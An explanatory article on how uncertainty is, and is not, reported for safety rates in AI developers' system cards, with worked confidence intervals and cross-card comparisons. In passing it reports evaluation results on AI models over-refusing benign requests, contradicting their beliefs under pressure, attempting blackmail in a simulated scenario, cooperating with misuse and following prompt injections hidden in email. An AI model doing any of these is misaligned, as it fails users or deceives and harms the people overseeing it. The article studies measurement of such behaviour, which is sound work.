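# How Uncertainty Is Reported for Safety Metrics in AI System Cards and Model Cards

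## Safety rates in system cards and the noise in them

A system card is a document, published with a new model, in which an AI developer describes the tests it ran before release, the safeguards around the model and the weaknesses it found. Most of the safety findings are percentages, such as how often the model gave no help with a harmful request, turned away a reasonable one, or kept to what it believes under pressure from a user. Developers print these percentages beside those of earlier models and describe the results with phrases such as "comparable" or "slightly below". But each percentage comes from a finite test, and a second run of the same test would give a somewhat different number. A reader can tell whether a gap between two models exceeds that variation only if the developer reports how uncertain each figure is. Many rates in these documents are point estimates (single values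 such as 98.4%) with no range, and others carry an undefined ±.

### The documents and their readers

"Model card" is an older term than "system card". In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- to two-page record to accompany any trained machine-learning model, covering its intended uses, evaluation data and performance for different groups of people. They asked developers to give confidence intervals where possible and to show variation with error bars. Their sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, included 95% confidence intervals.

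The documents have grown a great deal since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long and covers weapons-related knowledge, hacking ability, responses to harmful requests and honesty, among many other topics. OpenAI also calls its documents system cards, while Google still calls them model cards, but the difference in name matters little for reading the numbers.

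Mitchell and colleagues expected model cards to be read by engineers choosing a model, companies deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions. Outside reviewers now also read the cards line by line and notice small differences. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, notes that the model refused 0.23% of benign requests, against 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Claude Opus 4.1, and calls the change "importantly worse". That may well be right, but it depends on the number of prompts tested, which the percentages don't show. On 10,000 prompts, the first two rates would mean 23 refusals against 5, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. On 1,000 prompts, they would mean about two refusals against one or none, which would not be evidence of a real difference.

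### How a safety rate is made

The developer assembles a set of test prompts and collects one or more of the model's responses to each. A grader, often another language model following written instructions, labels every response. The safety rate is the share of responses with a given label.

Anthropic's harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests, drawn from 16 policy areas in seven languages, for which Claude's response did not facilitate the requested harm. The same model can have more than one rate. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34% through the API, the interface for software developers, and 98.54% on claude.ai, the consumer product, where Anthropic places a long set of safety instructions (the system prompt) before the conversation. OpenAI's counterpart is the safe completion rate, the share of responses that its safety policies do not disallow.

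The over-refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines among those that touch a sensitive subject but deserve an answer. Claude Opus 5 declined 0.09% of them through the API. Neither this rate nor the harmless response rate means much alone, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the second. In September 2026 Anthropic called the results for Claude Mythos 5.1 mixed because the model rarely over-refused but gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

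Honesty rates are less uniform. On MASK, a public test, the grader checks whether a model contradicts its separately elicited belief when a user or the system prompt pushes it to. The honesty rate is the fraction of prompts without such a contradiction. Other honesty tests measure factual error. On AA-Omniscience, a set of closed-book questions, each answer is correct, incorrect or an abstention, and the net score is the correct share minus the incorrect share. Claude Opus 5 gave more correct answers on this test than Claude Opus 4.8 but also more incorrect ones, so which model appears more honest depends on which of the two rates a reader compares.

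### Standard errors and confidence intervals

If a developer sends 1,000 harmful prompts to a model and 990 of the responses are harmless, the point estimate of the harmless-response rate is 99.0%. Another 1,000 prompts of the same sort might well have produced 987 or 993 harmless responses. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the rate that endless sampling would give. For a rate p from n independent prompts, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.99 × 0.01/1,000), or 0.31 percentage points.

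A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For large samples, it extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this formula to developers of language models, along with several refinements. In the example, the interval runs from 98.4% to 99.6%. Safety tests are meant to find failures, and the corresponding interval for the failure rate is 0.4% to 1.6%, a fourfold range.

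This simple interval works poorly near 0% and 100%, where most safety rates fall. Because it is symmetrical, it can extend past the possible values, and at a perfect score its width shrinks to zero. The child-safety results for Claude Opus 5 and related models show both problems. Claude Fable 5's over-refusal rate on claude.ai is 0.12% (± 0.15%), a range that extends below zero, and the scores of 100% have no range at all. The Wilson interval avoids both problems by including every true rate that would make the observed count unsurprising. For 990 out of 1,000, it runs from 98.2% to 99.5%, extending further toward the worse values. It also keeps some width when a model has no failures. For that case, statisticians have a shortcut called the rule of three, which gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

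The choice between the two intervals makes little difference with thousands of prompts, but it can matter for smaller tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in a position paper that methods based on the Central Limit Theorem, such as the simple interval, fail to give adequate uncertainty estimates on small, specialised test sets. Whichever interval is used, the margin depends on the number of prompts. An honesty rate of 90% on the 904 public prompts of MASK would have a margin of about two percentage points either side.

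A ± in a table may be a 95% margin or a single standard error, which is about half as wide. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a post on the newsletter Stats for Evals, finds that developers' error bars are almost always standard errors and mostly lack a clear label. Anthropic labels the intervals in its MASK chart as 95%, but the caption of its table of harmless response rates doesn't explain the ±. In that table, Claude Opus 5 scores 96.34% (± 0.16%). The 95% confidence interval is 96.18% to 96.50% if the ± is a 95% margin, or 96.03% to 96.65% if it is a standard error.

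### Why a difference is less certain than either rate

If a second model gives 980 harmless responses out of 1,000, its rate is 98.0%, with a standard error of 0.44 points. The first model seems safer, with a rate one point higher and 10 failures instead of 20. But both rates are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.31² + 0.44²), or 0.54 points, which is larger than either one alone. The 95% interval for the difference runs from just under zero to 2.1 points, so the result does not quite settle which model is safer.

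A developer can compare two models more precisely than this when both answered the same prompts, because some prompts are hard for every model and that shared difficulty cancels out. If seven of the first model's ten failures came on prompts that the second model also failed, the models differ on only 16 prompts, with the first doing better on 13 and the second on 3. The standard error of the difference falls to 0.40 points, and the interval, from 0.2 to 1.8, excludes zero. An outsider cannot do this calculation from two published percentages because it requires the prompt-by-prompt results, which only the developer has.

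When a test is small, the difference between two models' rates can be nearly uninformative. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 5 behaved appropriately 69% of the time (± 9%) through the API, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 61% of the time (± 10%). Anthropic describes the two as comparable overall. If the ± is a 95% margin, which is the generous reading, and the two tests are separate samples, the newer model could be anywhere from about 5 points worse to 21 points better. "Comparable" here means that the test did not show a clear difference, which is a weaker claim than that the models perform alike.

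### What moves a rate, and what an interval covers

These calculations cover only the uncertainty from random sampling. A published rate can change for at least five reasons, and an ordinary interval accounts for only some of them.

A test set is a small selection of the prompts people might send. A confidence interval accounts for chance in that selection by assuming, as Miller explains, that the prompts are a random draw from a much larger population. Developers rarely draw them that way. The main safety benchmark in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists of difficult cases, chosen because OpenAI's existing models had not yet responded ideally to them, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average use. The interval then applies only to similarly difficult prompts. It also assumes that the prompts are independent, which translations of the same question are not.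 Miller examined a set of school mathematics problems in which 250 questions each appear in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but the correct figure was 1.62. If Anthropic's seven languages hold translations of the same requests, the standard errors of its rates need the same correction.

Language models choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, while varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). Depending on the model, responses to between 18% and 28% of the prompts varied among refusal, partial help and full compliance. These differences partly cancel out in an overall rate, and models of this size are a poor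 guide to Claude or GPT, so the figures mainly show that a single response is unreliable evidence of how a model treats a prompt. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many models on the same questions and found that the noise from reruns typically exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. An ordinary confidence interval accounts for rerun noise if it is calculated from one score per prompt, whether that score comes from a single response or an average of several. The interval is too narrow if the developer counts repeated responses to one prompt as separate evidence. Anthropic pools results with Claude's extended reasoning switched on and off, so the intervals in its tables could be too narrow, depending on how it counted those responses.

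An ordinary confidence interval does not account for a grader's mistakes, because its formula assumes that every label is correct. Larsen had two different language models grade the same responses, and they agreed on 89.1% of them. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the responses could raise the share of harmful responses that a safety grader missed by as much as 24 percentage points. This can distort comparisons between models, since a new model usually writes differently from the old one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which audited graders against 6,442 samples verified by people, similarly warns that a model may appear robust because the grader misreads its response style. Even a good grader's errors matter when the rate is near 100%. If a grader wrongly flags one in every hundred harmless responses, a model that never fails will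 get a harmless response rate of 99%. A larger test only narrows the interval around the wrong number. Physicists call such errors systematic, and Seryakov, a former CERN physicist, complains in *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About* that AI papers mostly leave them out.

Developers change their test prompts, policies and graders between releases. Anthropic notes under its tables that scores for earlier models differ from those in previous cards because of "routine evaluation updates", and OpenAI advises against comparing scores directly with those in its older cards. A confidence interval applies only to the version of the test it was calculated for. Developers can make scores comparable by rerunning older models on the new test, which both companies do for a few recent models.

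A model's name can cover several versions of it. Anthropic saves snapshots during training and states that its results come from the final one unless it specifies otherwise. The claude.ai results for Claude Opus 5, however, used a near-final version of the system prompt. OpenAI cautions that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. An interval around a snapshot's score applies only to that snapshot. If the older model has changed since its own card came out, part of any apparent improvement or decline in the new model may be due to changes in the older one.

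## The same Claude models scored again in later system cards

Anthropic retests a few older models for each new system card, so these models have several published scores on what looks like the same test. The scores can differ by more than a point.

The table below shows scores for four models. The first score for each comes from the model's own card, and the second, where there is one, comes from a later card. Opus 4's second score comes from Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), a short card for an updated model, Claude Opus 4.1. Opus 4.6's second score comes from the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners. In May 2026 Anthropic began reporting separate rates for the API and claude.ai. Sonnet 5 has scores only from its own card because that card is the latest in the table.

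| Model | Published by | Harmless response rate | Over-refusal rate | Test conditions and changes that Anthropic states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Anthropic, May 2025, own card | 98.43% (± 0.30%) | 0.07% (± 0.07%) | Several languages |
| Opus 4 | Anthropic, August 2025, Opus 4.1 card | 97.27% (± 0.43%) | 0.05% (± 0.07%) | English only; some prompts refreshed; policy areas added |
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, February 2026, own card | 99.64% (± 0.05%) | 0.68% (± 0.07%) | Hindi and explosives prompts added |
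| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, April 2026, Mythos Preview card | 99.27% (± 0.07%) | 0.71% (± 0.07%) | Illegal drugs added; eating disorders split from suicide and self-harm; child-abuse prompts reorganised |
| Opus 4.8, API | Anthropic, May 2026, own card | 97.98% (± 0.11%) | 0.36% (± 0.04%) | New grader: Opus 4.6 instead of Sonnet 4 |
| Opus 4.8, API | Anthropic, June 2026, Sonnet 5 card | 97.46% (± 0.13%) | 0.35% (± 0.04%) | "Routine evaluation updates" |
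| Opus 4.8, claude.ai | Anthropic, May 2026, own card | 99.17% (± 0.07%) | 0.49% (± 0.05%) | As for the API |
| Opus 4.8, claude.ai | Anthropic, June 2026, Sonnet 5 card | 98.79% (± 0.09%) | 0.55% (± 0.06%) | As for the API |
| Sonnet 5, API | Anthropic, June 2026, own card | 96.65% (± 0.15%) | 0.59% (± 0.05%) | Same test as Opus 4.8's June scores |
| Sonnet 5, claude.ai | Anthropic, June 2026, own card | 99.20% (± 0.07%) | 1.54% (± 0.10%) | Same test as Opus 4.8's June scores |

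Every time Anthropic scored a model again, its harmless response rate fell, while its over-refusal rate hardly changed. If the changes were due to chance alone, harmless response rates would rise about as often as they fell. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which appears in the last three of these cards, had a harmless response rate of 98.53% in April 2026, 98.18% in May and 97.71% in June, while its over-refusal rate stayed at 0.40% or 0.41%.

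### Opus 4 in May and August 2025

Anthropic first reported a harmless response rate of 98.43% for Opus 4. Three months later it reported 97.27% for the same model, 1.16 points lower. The share of responses that helped with a harmful request was 1.57% in the first test and 2.73% in the second, an increase of about three-quarters.

If each ± is a 95% margin and the two tests are independent samples, the margin for the difference is √(0.30² + 0.43²), or 0.52 points, which gives a 95% range for the drop of 0.64 to 1.68 points. If the ± values are standard errors, the range is 0.13 to 2.19 points. Neither range includes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

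Anthropic had changed the test in three ways. It ran the August version in English only, refreshed a small subset of the prompts and added policy areas. The published figures don't show how much each change affected the scores, or whether it raised or lowered them. In Anthropic's February 2026 results by language, Opus 4.6 scored lower in English (99.11%) than overall (99.64%), but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher in English (98.60% against 97.95%). So testing Opus 4 only in English could have raised or lowered its score.

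Anthropic could separate these effects with results it presumably has, such as Opus 4's English-only score from May or its scores on the prompts that both tests share. Outsiders have only the two totals, which also vary by chance, so the true effect of the revision could be half a point larger or smaller than 1.16. The two tests may also have used different safeguards. In May, Anthropic reported a second score for Opus 4, 98.76%, with extra safeguards that blocked all harmful responses to the biology prompts. It did not specify in August whether those safeguards were on.

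The drop is nearly as large as the improvement that Anthropic reported for the new model. Opus 4.1 scored 98.76% (± 0.29%), 1.49 points above Opus 4 on the same August test. By the same calculation, the gain lies between 0.97 and 2.01 points, which is good evidence of an improvement. The failure rate fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%, although Anthropic describes the results for the two reasoning settings as "slight improvements". Compared with the score in Opus 4's own card, the gain is only 0.33 points, with a margin of 0.42, so a reader using that score might conclude that the update made no clear difference.

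### Comparing models within one card

Two models in the same card get the same prompts and the same grader, so a harder test should lower both scores but keep most of the gap between them.

Anthropic's May and June 2026 cards allow a check on this because both include Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. From May to June, Opus 4.8's score fell by 0.52 points on the API and Sonnet 4.6's fell by 0.47. On claude.ai, their scores fell by 0.38 and 0.39. The gap between the two models changed by only 0.05 points on the API and 0.01 on claude.ai.

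In the May card, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.98% on the API, up from 97.43% for Opus 4.7. In the June card, Opus 4.8 scored 97.46%. Comparing that score with Opus 4.7's May score would misleadingly suggest that Opus 4.8 had barely improved.

A comparison within one card could still favour the new model, because Anthropic's testers report the problems they find to the team training it. The new model has therefore had a chance to improve on roughly the current test, while the older ones have not. If this had raised Opus 4.8's May score much, its score should have fallen more than Sonnet 4.6's when the test changed in June, and it didn't. This is some reassurance, though it comes from only one pair of models.

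Anthropic doesn't always score models in the same card the same way, either. In June, it scored Mythos and Fable models only with extended reasoning on, but averaged the scores of Opus and Sonnet models over runs with it on and off. In the April card, Mythos Preview scored 97.35% with reasoning and 98.33% without, so its June score of 95.86% is not quite comparable with Opus 4.8's 97.46% in the same table.

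### Revisions that affect models differently

An outsider can sometimes connect two cards through a model that appears in both. Opus 4.6 scored 99.64% in its own card and Opus 4.8 scored 97.98% in its own, which looks like a decline of 1.66 points. Sonnet 4.6 can serve as the link. It was 0.74 points behind Opus 4.6 in April and 0.20 points ahead of Opus 4.8 in May, so Opus 4.8 should be about 0.94 points behind Opus 4.6. The remaining 0.72 points would come from changes to the test. (This takes the April scores, like the May API scores, to be for models without a system prompt.)

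The estimate depends on each revision lowering every model's score by the same amount, which isn't always true. When Anthropic added prompts about illegal drugs in April 2026, Mythos Preview responded inappropriately to more than 25% of them and Opus 4.6 to less than 5%. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's lower overall score (97.84%, against 99.27% for Opus 4.6) almost entirely to this category. The scores support this explanation. If the category makes up a sixteenth of the test, a 20-point gap within it would account for 1.25 of the 1.43 points between the overall scores. On a separate set of harder prompts that did not include illegal drugs, the two models scored 99.14% and 99.19%.

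The comparison within the April card is sound, but only for the mix of prompts that Anthropic chose. Without the drug prompts, the two models would probably have looked about equal. A reader who wants to know which model is safer has to decide how much the drug prompts matter, and the overall rate doesn't make that clear.

Revising an evaluation can reverse the order of two models. In Anthropic's April results for simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Mythos Preview behaved appropriately 94% of the time (± 7%) and Sonnet 4.6 76% (± 12%). For the May card, Anthropic replaced both the model that plays the user and the model that grades the conversation. Mythos Preview then scored 54% (± 14%) and Sonnet 4.6 scored 70% (± 13%). If the ± values are 95% margins, the gap between the models changed by 34 points with a margin of about 24, which is more than chance would easily produce.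 In June, Mythos Preview scored 70% (± 13%). That 16-point rise has a margin of 19, so it may be noise.

### A test that stayed the same

Anthropic introduced the harder prompts mentioned above in February 2026, after recent models had come close to perfect scores on the standard test. A model wrote the prompts, and Anthropic then disguised the harmful intent in some and added elaborate justifications to the harmless ones. In April, Anthropic reran what it called the identical evaluations with 1,000 prompts per policy area instead of 5,000. Opus 4.6 scored 99.18% (± 0.04%) the first time and 99.19% (± 0.11%) the second.

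Over the same two months, its score on the revised standard test fell by 0.37 points, with a margin of 0.09. Since its score barely changed on the fixed test, the revised test was most likely harder. This evidence is indirect because the fixed prompts were only in English and covered fewer topics. But it is the best available for distinguishing the effect of test revisions from noise, and it exists only because Anthropic kept one set of prompts unchanged.

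The April run also helps show what the ± means. The harmful half of the harder test had 1,000 prompts in each of 14 policy areas, and Anthropic ran every prompt with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 28,000 responses. At a rate of 99.19%, 28,000 independent responses give a standard error of 0.054 points and a 95% margin of 0.105. Anthropic printed ± 0.11%, so the ± in that table is almost certainly a 95% margin. Anthropic also appears to have treated the two responses to each prompt as independent, since 14,000 responses would give a margin of 0.15. The printed margin may therefore be too narrow.

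Margins in other cards may follow a different rule, so ± values from different cards may not measure quite the same thing. In May 2025, Anthropic used "tens of thousands" of test prompts per model. For 20,000 independent prompts, the simple formula would give Opus 4 a 95% margin of 0.17 points, but the printed margin was 0.30. Anthropic may have allowed for the similarity between related prompts, such as translations, but it doesn't explain the calculation.

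### Anthropic's warning and its reasons

Under its February 2026 tables, Anthropic wrote that results for previous models differ from earlier cards "due to the inclusion of new prompts and languages in our evaluation bank". In June, it cited only "routine evaluation updates". Its May explanation of the new grader was more specific, though it explains the direction of the change but not its size. The old grader tended to give scores at the extremes of the scale, while the new one gave more in the middle and so caught moderate violations that had previously passed as harmless.

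Anthropic handled this problem well by rerunning the older models. Reprinting Opus 4's old 98.43% beside Opus 4.1's 98.76% would have understated the improvement. Anthropic also has good reasons to keep changing the prompts. It describes its standard tests as nearly saturated, and it is hard to tell which model is better when all of them score close to 100%. Its policy experts update the prompts to keep up with new threats and with how people use Claude.

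But rerunning older models only helps with comparisons inside the new card. Someone who wants to know whether Claude has become safer over a year has to combine several cards, and the warning is too vague to help much with that. Publishing the old and new scores side by side, with the change in each policy area, would help a lot. Anthropic made such comparisons harder in May 2026, when it retired the harder prompts because recent models had saturated them too. That is a reasonable judgement about the prompts' value for ranking new models, but they also provided a fixed reference point between cards.

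### Margins missing from the Opus 4.1 card

The August 2025 card also has comparisons that depend on an unreported margin of error. One uses the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a public test of whether a model's answers reflect stereotypes, such as those about age, gender or disability. On questions with enough context to settle the answer, Opus 4.1 had a bias score of −0.51 and Opus 4 had −0.60, where zero is best. Their accuracy was 90.7% and 91.1%, respectively. Anthropic bolded the better score in each column, noting that the bold "does not take into account the margin of error", and wrote in the text that any differences were within that margin.

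The claim is plausible for accuracy. A gap of 0.4 points between two rates near 91% is within the 95% margin of error for any test with fewer than about 40,000 independent questions. The bias scores are harder to check because they are not simple proportions. Opus 4's four results on this benchmark match those in Anthropic's May card to the last digit, so Anthropic probably copied them instead of running the test again. Reusing old results matters less here than it would for the harmful requests, because this benchmark is public and standard.

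The bold type is more misleading in the over-refusal table, where the caption has no such caution. Anthropic bolded the lower rate, Opus 4's 0.05% (± 0.07%), against 0.08% (± 0.09%) for Opus 4.1. The gap is 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.11. Anthropic's text correctly calls the two models comparable, but a reader who skims the table will think Opus 4 did better. Later cards include similar cautions. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 94.5% for political even-handedness, which it described as within the margin of error of Sonnet 4.6's 96.0% but a slight regression from Opus 4.6's 97.4%. Readers can only guess that the margin is between 1.5 and 2.9 points.

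For several other tests in the August 2025 card, Anthropic compared the models only in words, without giving rates. It called Opus 4.1's child-safety results comparable to Opus 4's and its susceptibility to prompt injection (hidden instructions planted in the material a model reads) "very similar". The charts in the alignment section do have labelled 95% intervals. One chart covers a simulated scenario in which models may attempt blackmail, where Anthropic found no significant difference between the two models. Anthropic ran that test on versions extremely similar, but not identical, to the released ones.

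Anthropic gave no interval for its main finding, that Opus 4.1 cooperated with egregious misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4 in 1,160 simulated conversations with each model. The 25% is the relative drop in the share of conversations that scored above 5 out of 10, while the chart and its error bars show the average score. The conversations also came from only 290 scenarios, about four for each, so they are not 1,160 independent observations. Because the two shares aren't given, the reduction could be from 40% of conversations to 30%, which is unlikely to be due to chance, or from 4% to 3%, which could plausibly be due to chance.

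## OpenAI's safety tables from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's safety tables usually have no margins of error or prompt counts. The text around them often states whether a change between models is statistically significant, meaning too large for chance to be a likely explanation, but readers usually lack the numbers they would need to check this. Anthropic, by contrast, usually prints a ± beside its safety rates but often doesn't explain what it means.

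### What the main rate measures

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses the name "not_unsafe" for its main safety metric, the share of responses that the company's policies do not disallow. By September 2026, OpenAI was calling this metric the safe completion rate and applying it to a model's actions as well as its words.

A refusal passes this test, so OpenAI charts over-refusal separately. It also cautions that some of the high jailbreak scores for GPT-6 Luna, a small, cheap model, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse. OpenAI runs the tests without the product-level safeguards that can block a response in ChatGPT, so the rates describe only the model.

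For GPT-5, OpenAI used two sets of prompts. Recent models scored close to perfectly on the standard set, which OpenAI said no longer gave a useful signal of small changes. Small differences between low failure rates take many prompts to detect. A difference between failure rates of 0.5% and 0.25% is significant only with about 4,600 prompts per model, while a difference between 10% and 5% needs about 210. OpenAI's replacement, the Production Benchmarks, consists of difficult conversations modelled on real use, many of them long and in several languages.

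Choosing cases that existing models handled badly can favour a new model. Some of those failures were due to chance or to quirks of the older models, so a new model that is no safer overall would still tend to do better on those cases.

OpenAI has also tried to estimate failure rates in ordinary use. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it took users' conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking and had the new model rewrite the last response. It estimated that 99.9534% of the new responses complied with its harassment policy, against 99.9441% for the older model. Distinguishing those two rates would take roughly 455,000 conversations per model, and OpenAI doesn't say how many it used. It uses these estimates only to check for very large increases in bad behaviour, which is reasonable.

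Seven weeks later, OpenAI compared GPT-5.4's real responses with new responses from the same model to the same kind of conversation. The rates should have been about the same in both sets, but they differed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that the method sometimes has significant biases, which an ordinary confidence interval would not have revealed.

### Claims about significance

OpenAI made claims about significance in at least six releases. The table covers its tests of disallowed content, images and simulated mental-health conversations. The table includes the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), on a fast model for everyday chat. In the GPT-5 row, OpenAI compared gpt-5-main, the fast model, with GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model, with o3.

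| Release | Changes OpenAI calls significant | Changes OpenAI calls not significant, or of low significance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | gpt-5-main: gains on violent and nonviolent illicit behaviour; falls on threatening hate and sexual exploitation | gpt-5-thinking: a fall on personal data and a gain on restricted personal data; gpt-5-main: falls on non-violent hate, threatening harassment and sexual content involving minors |
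| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | None | Falls on graphic violence and violent illicit behaviour |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | Gains on nonviolent illicit behaviour and self-harm | Fall on erotic images |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | None | Falls in "most categories"; falls on images |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | None | Fall on hateful images |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, September 2026 | Gains on erotic images | Sol's fall on extremism; Luna's falls on sexual content involving minors and on self-harm for under-18s; all changes in simulated mental-health conversations |

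OpenAI doesn't name the statistical test or the threshold beside any of these claims, and it doesn't give the number of prompts. It also doesn't say whether it compared the models prompt by prompt, which would be more precise, or whether it adjusted for the number of categories it checked. The phrase "low statistical significance", which OpenAI used in both of its March 2026 cards, is vaguer still because it could describe a result just short of the threshold or far short of it.

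OpenAI applied statistical significance most evenly for GPT-5, when it dismissed both a gain and a fall as not significant and acknowledged two significant regressions. It added that another of its models scored about as badly on threatening hate, and that its researchers had judged the sexual-exploitation failures to be of low severity. Since then, it has mostly used significance to discount falls in scores. For Astra, OpenAI reports better scores than for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories of its tests for users under 18, but does not say whether any of the gains is significant. It discusses statistical significance only for the fall on hateful images. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the launch summary for Astra, calls the model "significantly safer" in higher-risk scenarios, apparently in the everyday sense of the word.

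The results for GPT-5.3 Instant are hard to reconcile without the prompt counts. OpenAI discounts falls of 7.1 points on graphic violence (from 85.2% to 78.1%) and 3.9 points on violent illicit behaviour, but lists a fall of 2.8 points on self-harm as a regression. If both models answered the same number of prompts and the usual significance formula applies, the self-harm fall would be significant only with at least about 800 prompts per model, while the fall on violent illicit behaviour would be insignificant only with fewer than about 260. The self-harm test may have been much larger. OpenAI may also have taken the self-harm result more seriously because a separate test with simulated conversations also found a decline. When it tried the model with real users, however, it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and it said it would investigate the disagreement.

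OpenAI also wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant performed, on average, above GPT-5.1 Instant and below GPT-5.2 Instant. But in a simple average of the eight categories in its main table, GPT-5.3 Instant comes last with 90.5%, behind GPT-5.1 Instant with 90.9% and GPT-5.2 Instant with 91.6%. The scores are so close that the ranking depends on how the average is calculated. OpenAI's claim holds if the average also includes the three simulated-conversation tests, and it might hold if larger categories count for more.

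### A significant gain that later shrank

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking was generally on par with GPT-5.2 Thinking, with statistically significant improvements on nonviolent illicit behaviour and self-harm. On 23 April it published both models' scores again, alongside GPT-5.5's.

| Category | GPT-5.2 Thinking, March | GPT-5.2 Thinking, April | GPT-5.4 Thinking, March and April | GPT-5.5, April |
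|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 97.9% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 92.3% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Harassment | 81.0% | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.2% |
| Extremism | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.5% |
| Hate | 97.9% | 92.7% | 94.3% | 86.8% |
| Self-harm | 95.3% | 96.1% | 98.7% | 95.9% |
| Violence | 90.9% | 87.7% | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Sexual content | 96.1% | 94.0% | 93.3% | 92.5% |
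| Sexual content involving minors | 99.1% | 94.8% | 96.6% | 94.1% |

In the March figures, GPT-5.4 scored 7.7 points higher than GPT-5.2 on nonviolent illicit behaviour. Using the April score for GPT-5.2 instead reduces that gain to 0.7 points. On hate, the same substitution changes a fall of 3.6 points into a gain of 1.6.

In March, OpenAI may have compared GPT-5.4's scores on a revised test with older models' scores on the previous version, then rerun the older models by April. GPT-5.4's scores are identical to the third decimal place in all nine categories in both releases. OpenAI probably copied them, because a fresh run would almost certainly have changed some. The scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Thinking each changed in seven categories, and both models' scores moved in the same direction on nonviolent illicit behaviour, hate and violence. GPT-5.1 Thinking's score on nonviolent illicit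 behaviour rose from 83.7% to 99.0%. OpenAI doesn't explain the changes, and updates to the older models could account for some of them.

If that explanation is right, the gain on nonviolent illicit behaviour could have come from the prompts or the grader rather than the model, even if it was statistically significant.

OpenAI's warnings about comparing scores across system cards have become stronger. In 2025 and early 2026, it said that scores for older models came from their latest versions and might "vary slightly" from those published at launch. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, and again for Astra, OpenAI added that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores in older cards directly with the new ones. The stronger warning is more accurate, since a change of 15 points is not slight. In *GPT-5.6*, a review of that model's card, thezvi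 complains that changes in method made many of the card's measurements incompatible with those in earlier cards.

OpenAI does not specify in either version of the warning which scores it reran or when, so readers cannot tell from the warning whether the March comparison was fair.

### Estimating the missing sample sizes

The published rates still put some limits on the number of prompts. In the March table, GPT-5.4 gained 3.4 points on self-harm and fell 7.8 points on violence. OpenAI calls the gain significant and doesn't mention the fall. If both models were tested on the same number of prompts, the self-harm gain is significant only with roughly 190 or more prompts per model, and the violence fall is insignificant only with roughly 140 or fewer. So either the violence test was smaller than the self-harm test, or GPT-5.4 had a significant regression on violence that OpenAI left out of its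 summary.

Rates very close to 100% give more information about the number of responses tested. In April, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.999 on requests about self-harm that combine text and images. That score requires at least 667 responses, because a single failure among fewer would round to 0.998 or less. GPT-5.5 scored 0.987 on the same test. If each model gave 667 responses, GPT-5.5 failed about nine times and GPT-5.4 once, a difference that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. OpenAI says the regressions on images were not statistically significant.

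OpenAI could still be right if it corrected for having four image categories, because it would then have needed a result that chance produces only about 1% of the time. It could also be right if it collected several responses to each prompt, which would make the 667 responses equivalent to fewer independent ones, or if it used a grader that gives partial scores. But readers shouldn't have to infer the sample size from the rounding.

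The same reasoning applies to prompt injection attacks hidden in material from connected services such as email, where GPT-5.4 scored 0.998 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.963. The higher score implies at least 400 responses. With 400, GPT-5.5 would have failed about 15 times and GPT-5.4 once. If the responses were independent, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI published the scores but didn't comment on the drop.

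### Many categories at once

The more safety categories a developer compares, the more likely at least one difference will appear significant by chance. Suppose a developer compares two equally safe models on 14 independent categories and calls a difference significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The probability that no category crosses the threshold is 0.95^14, or about 0.49, so the probability of at least one false alarm is about 51%. About half of these false alarms would look like improvements, and the probability of at least one false regression is about 30%.

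A developer can avoid most false alarms by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of categories, which here gives about 0.36%, but this makes real regressions harder to detect. Without knowing which threshold OpenAI used, a reader can't tell whether to worry about a statistically significant fall or be reassured by an insignificant one.

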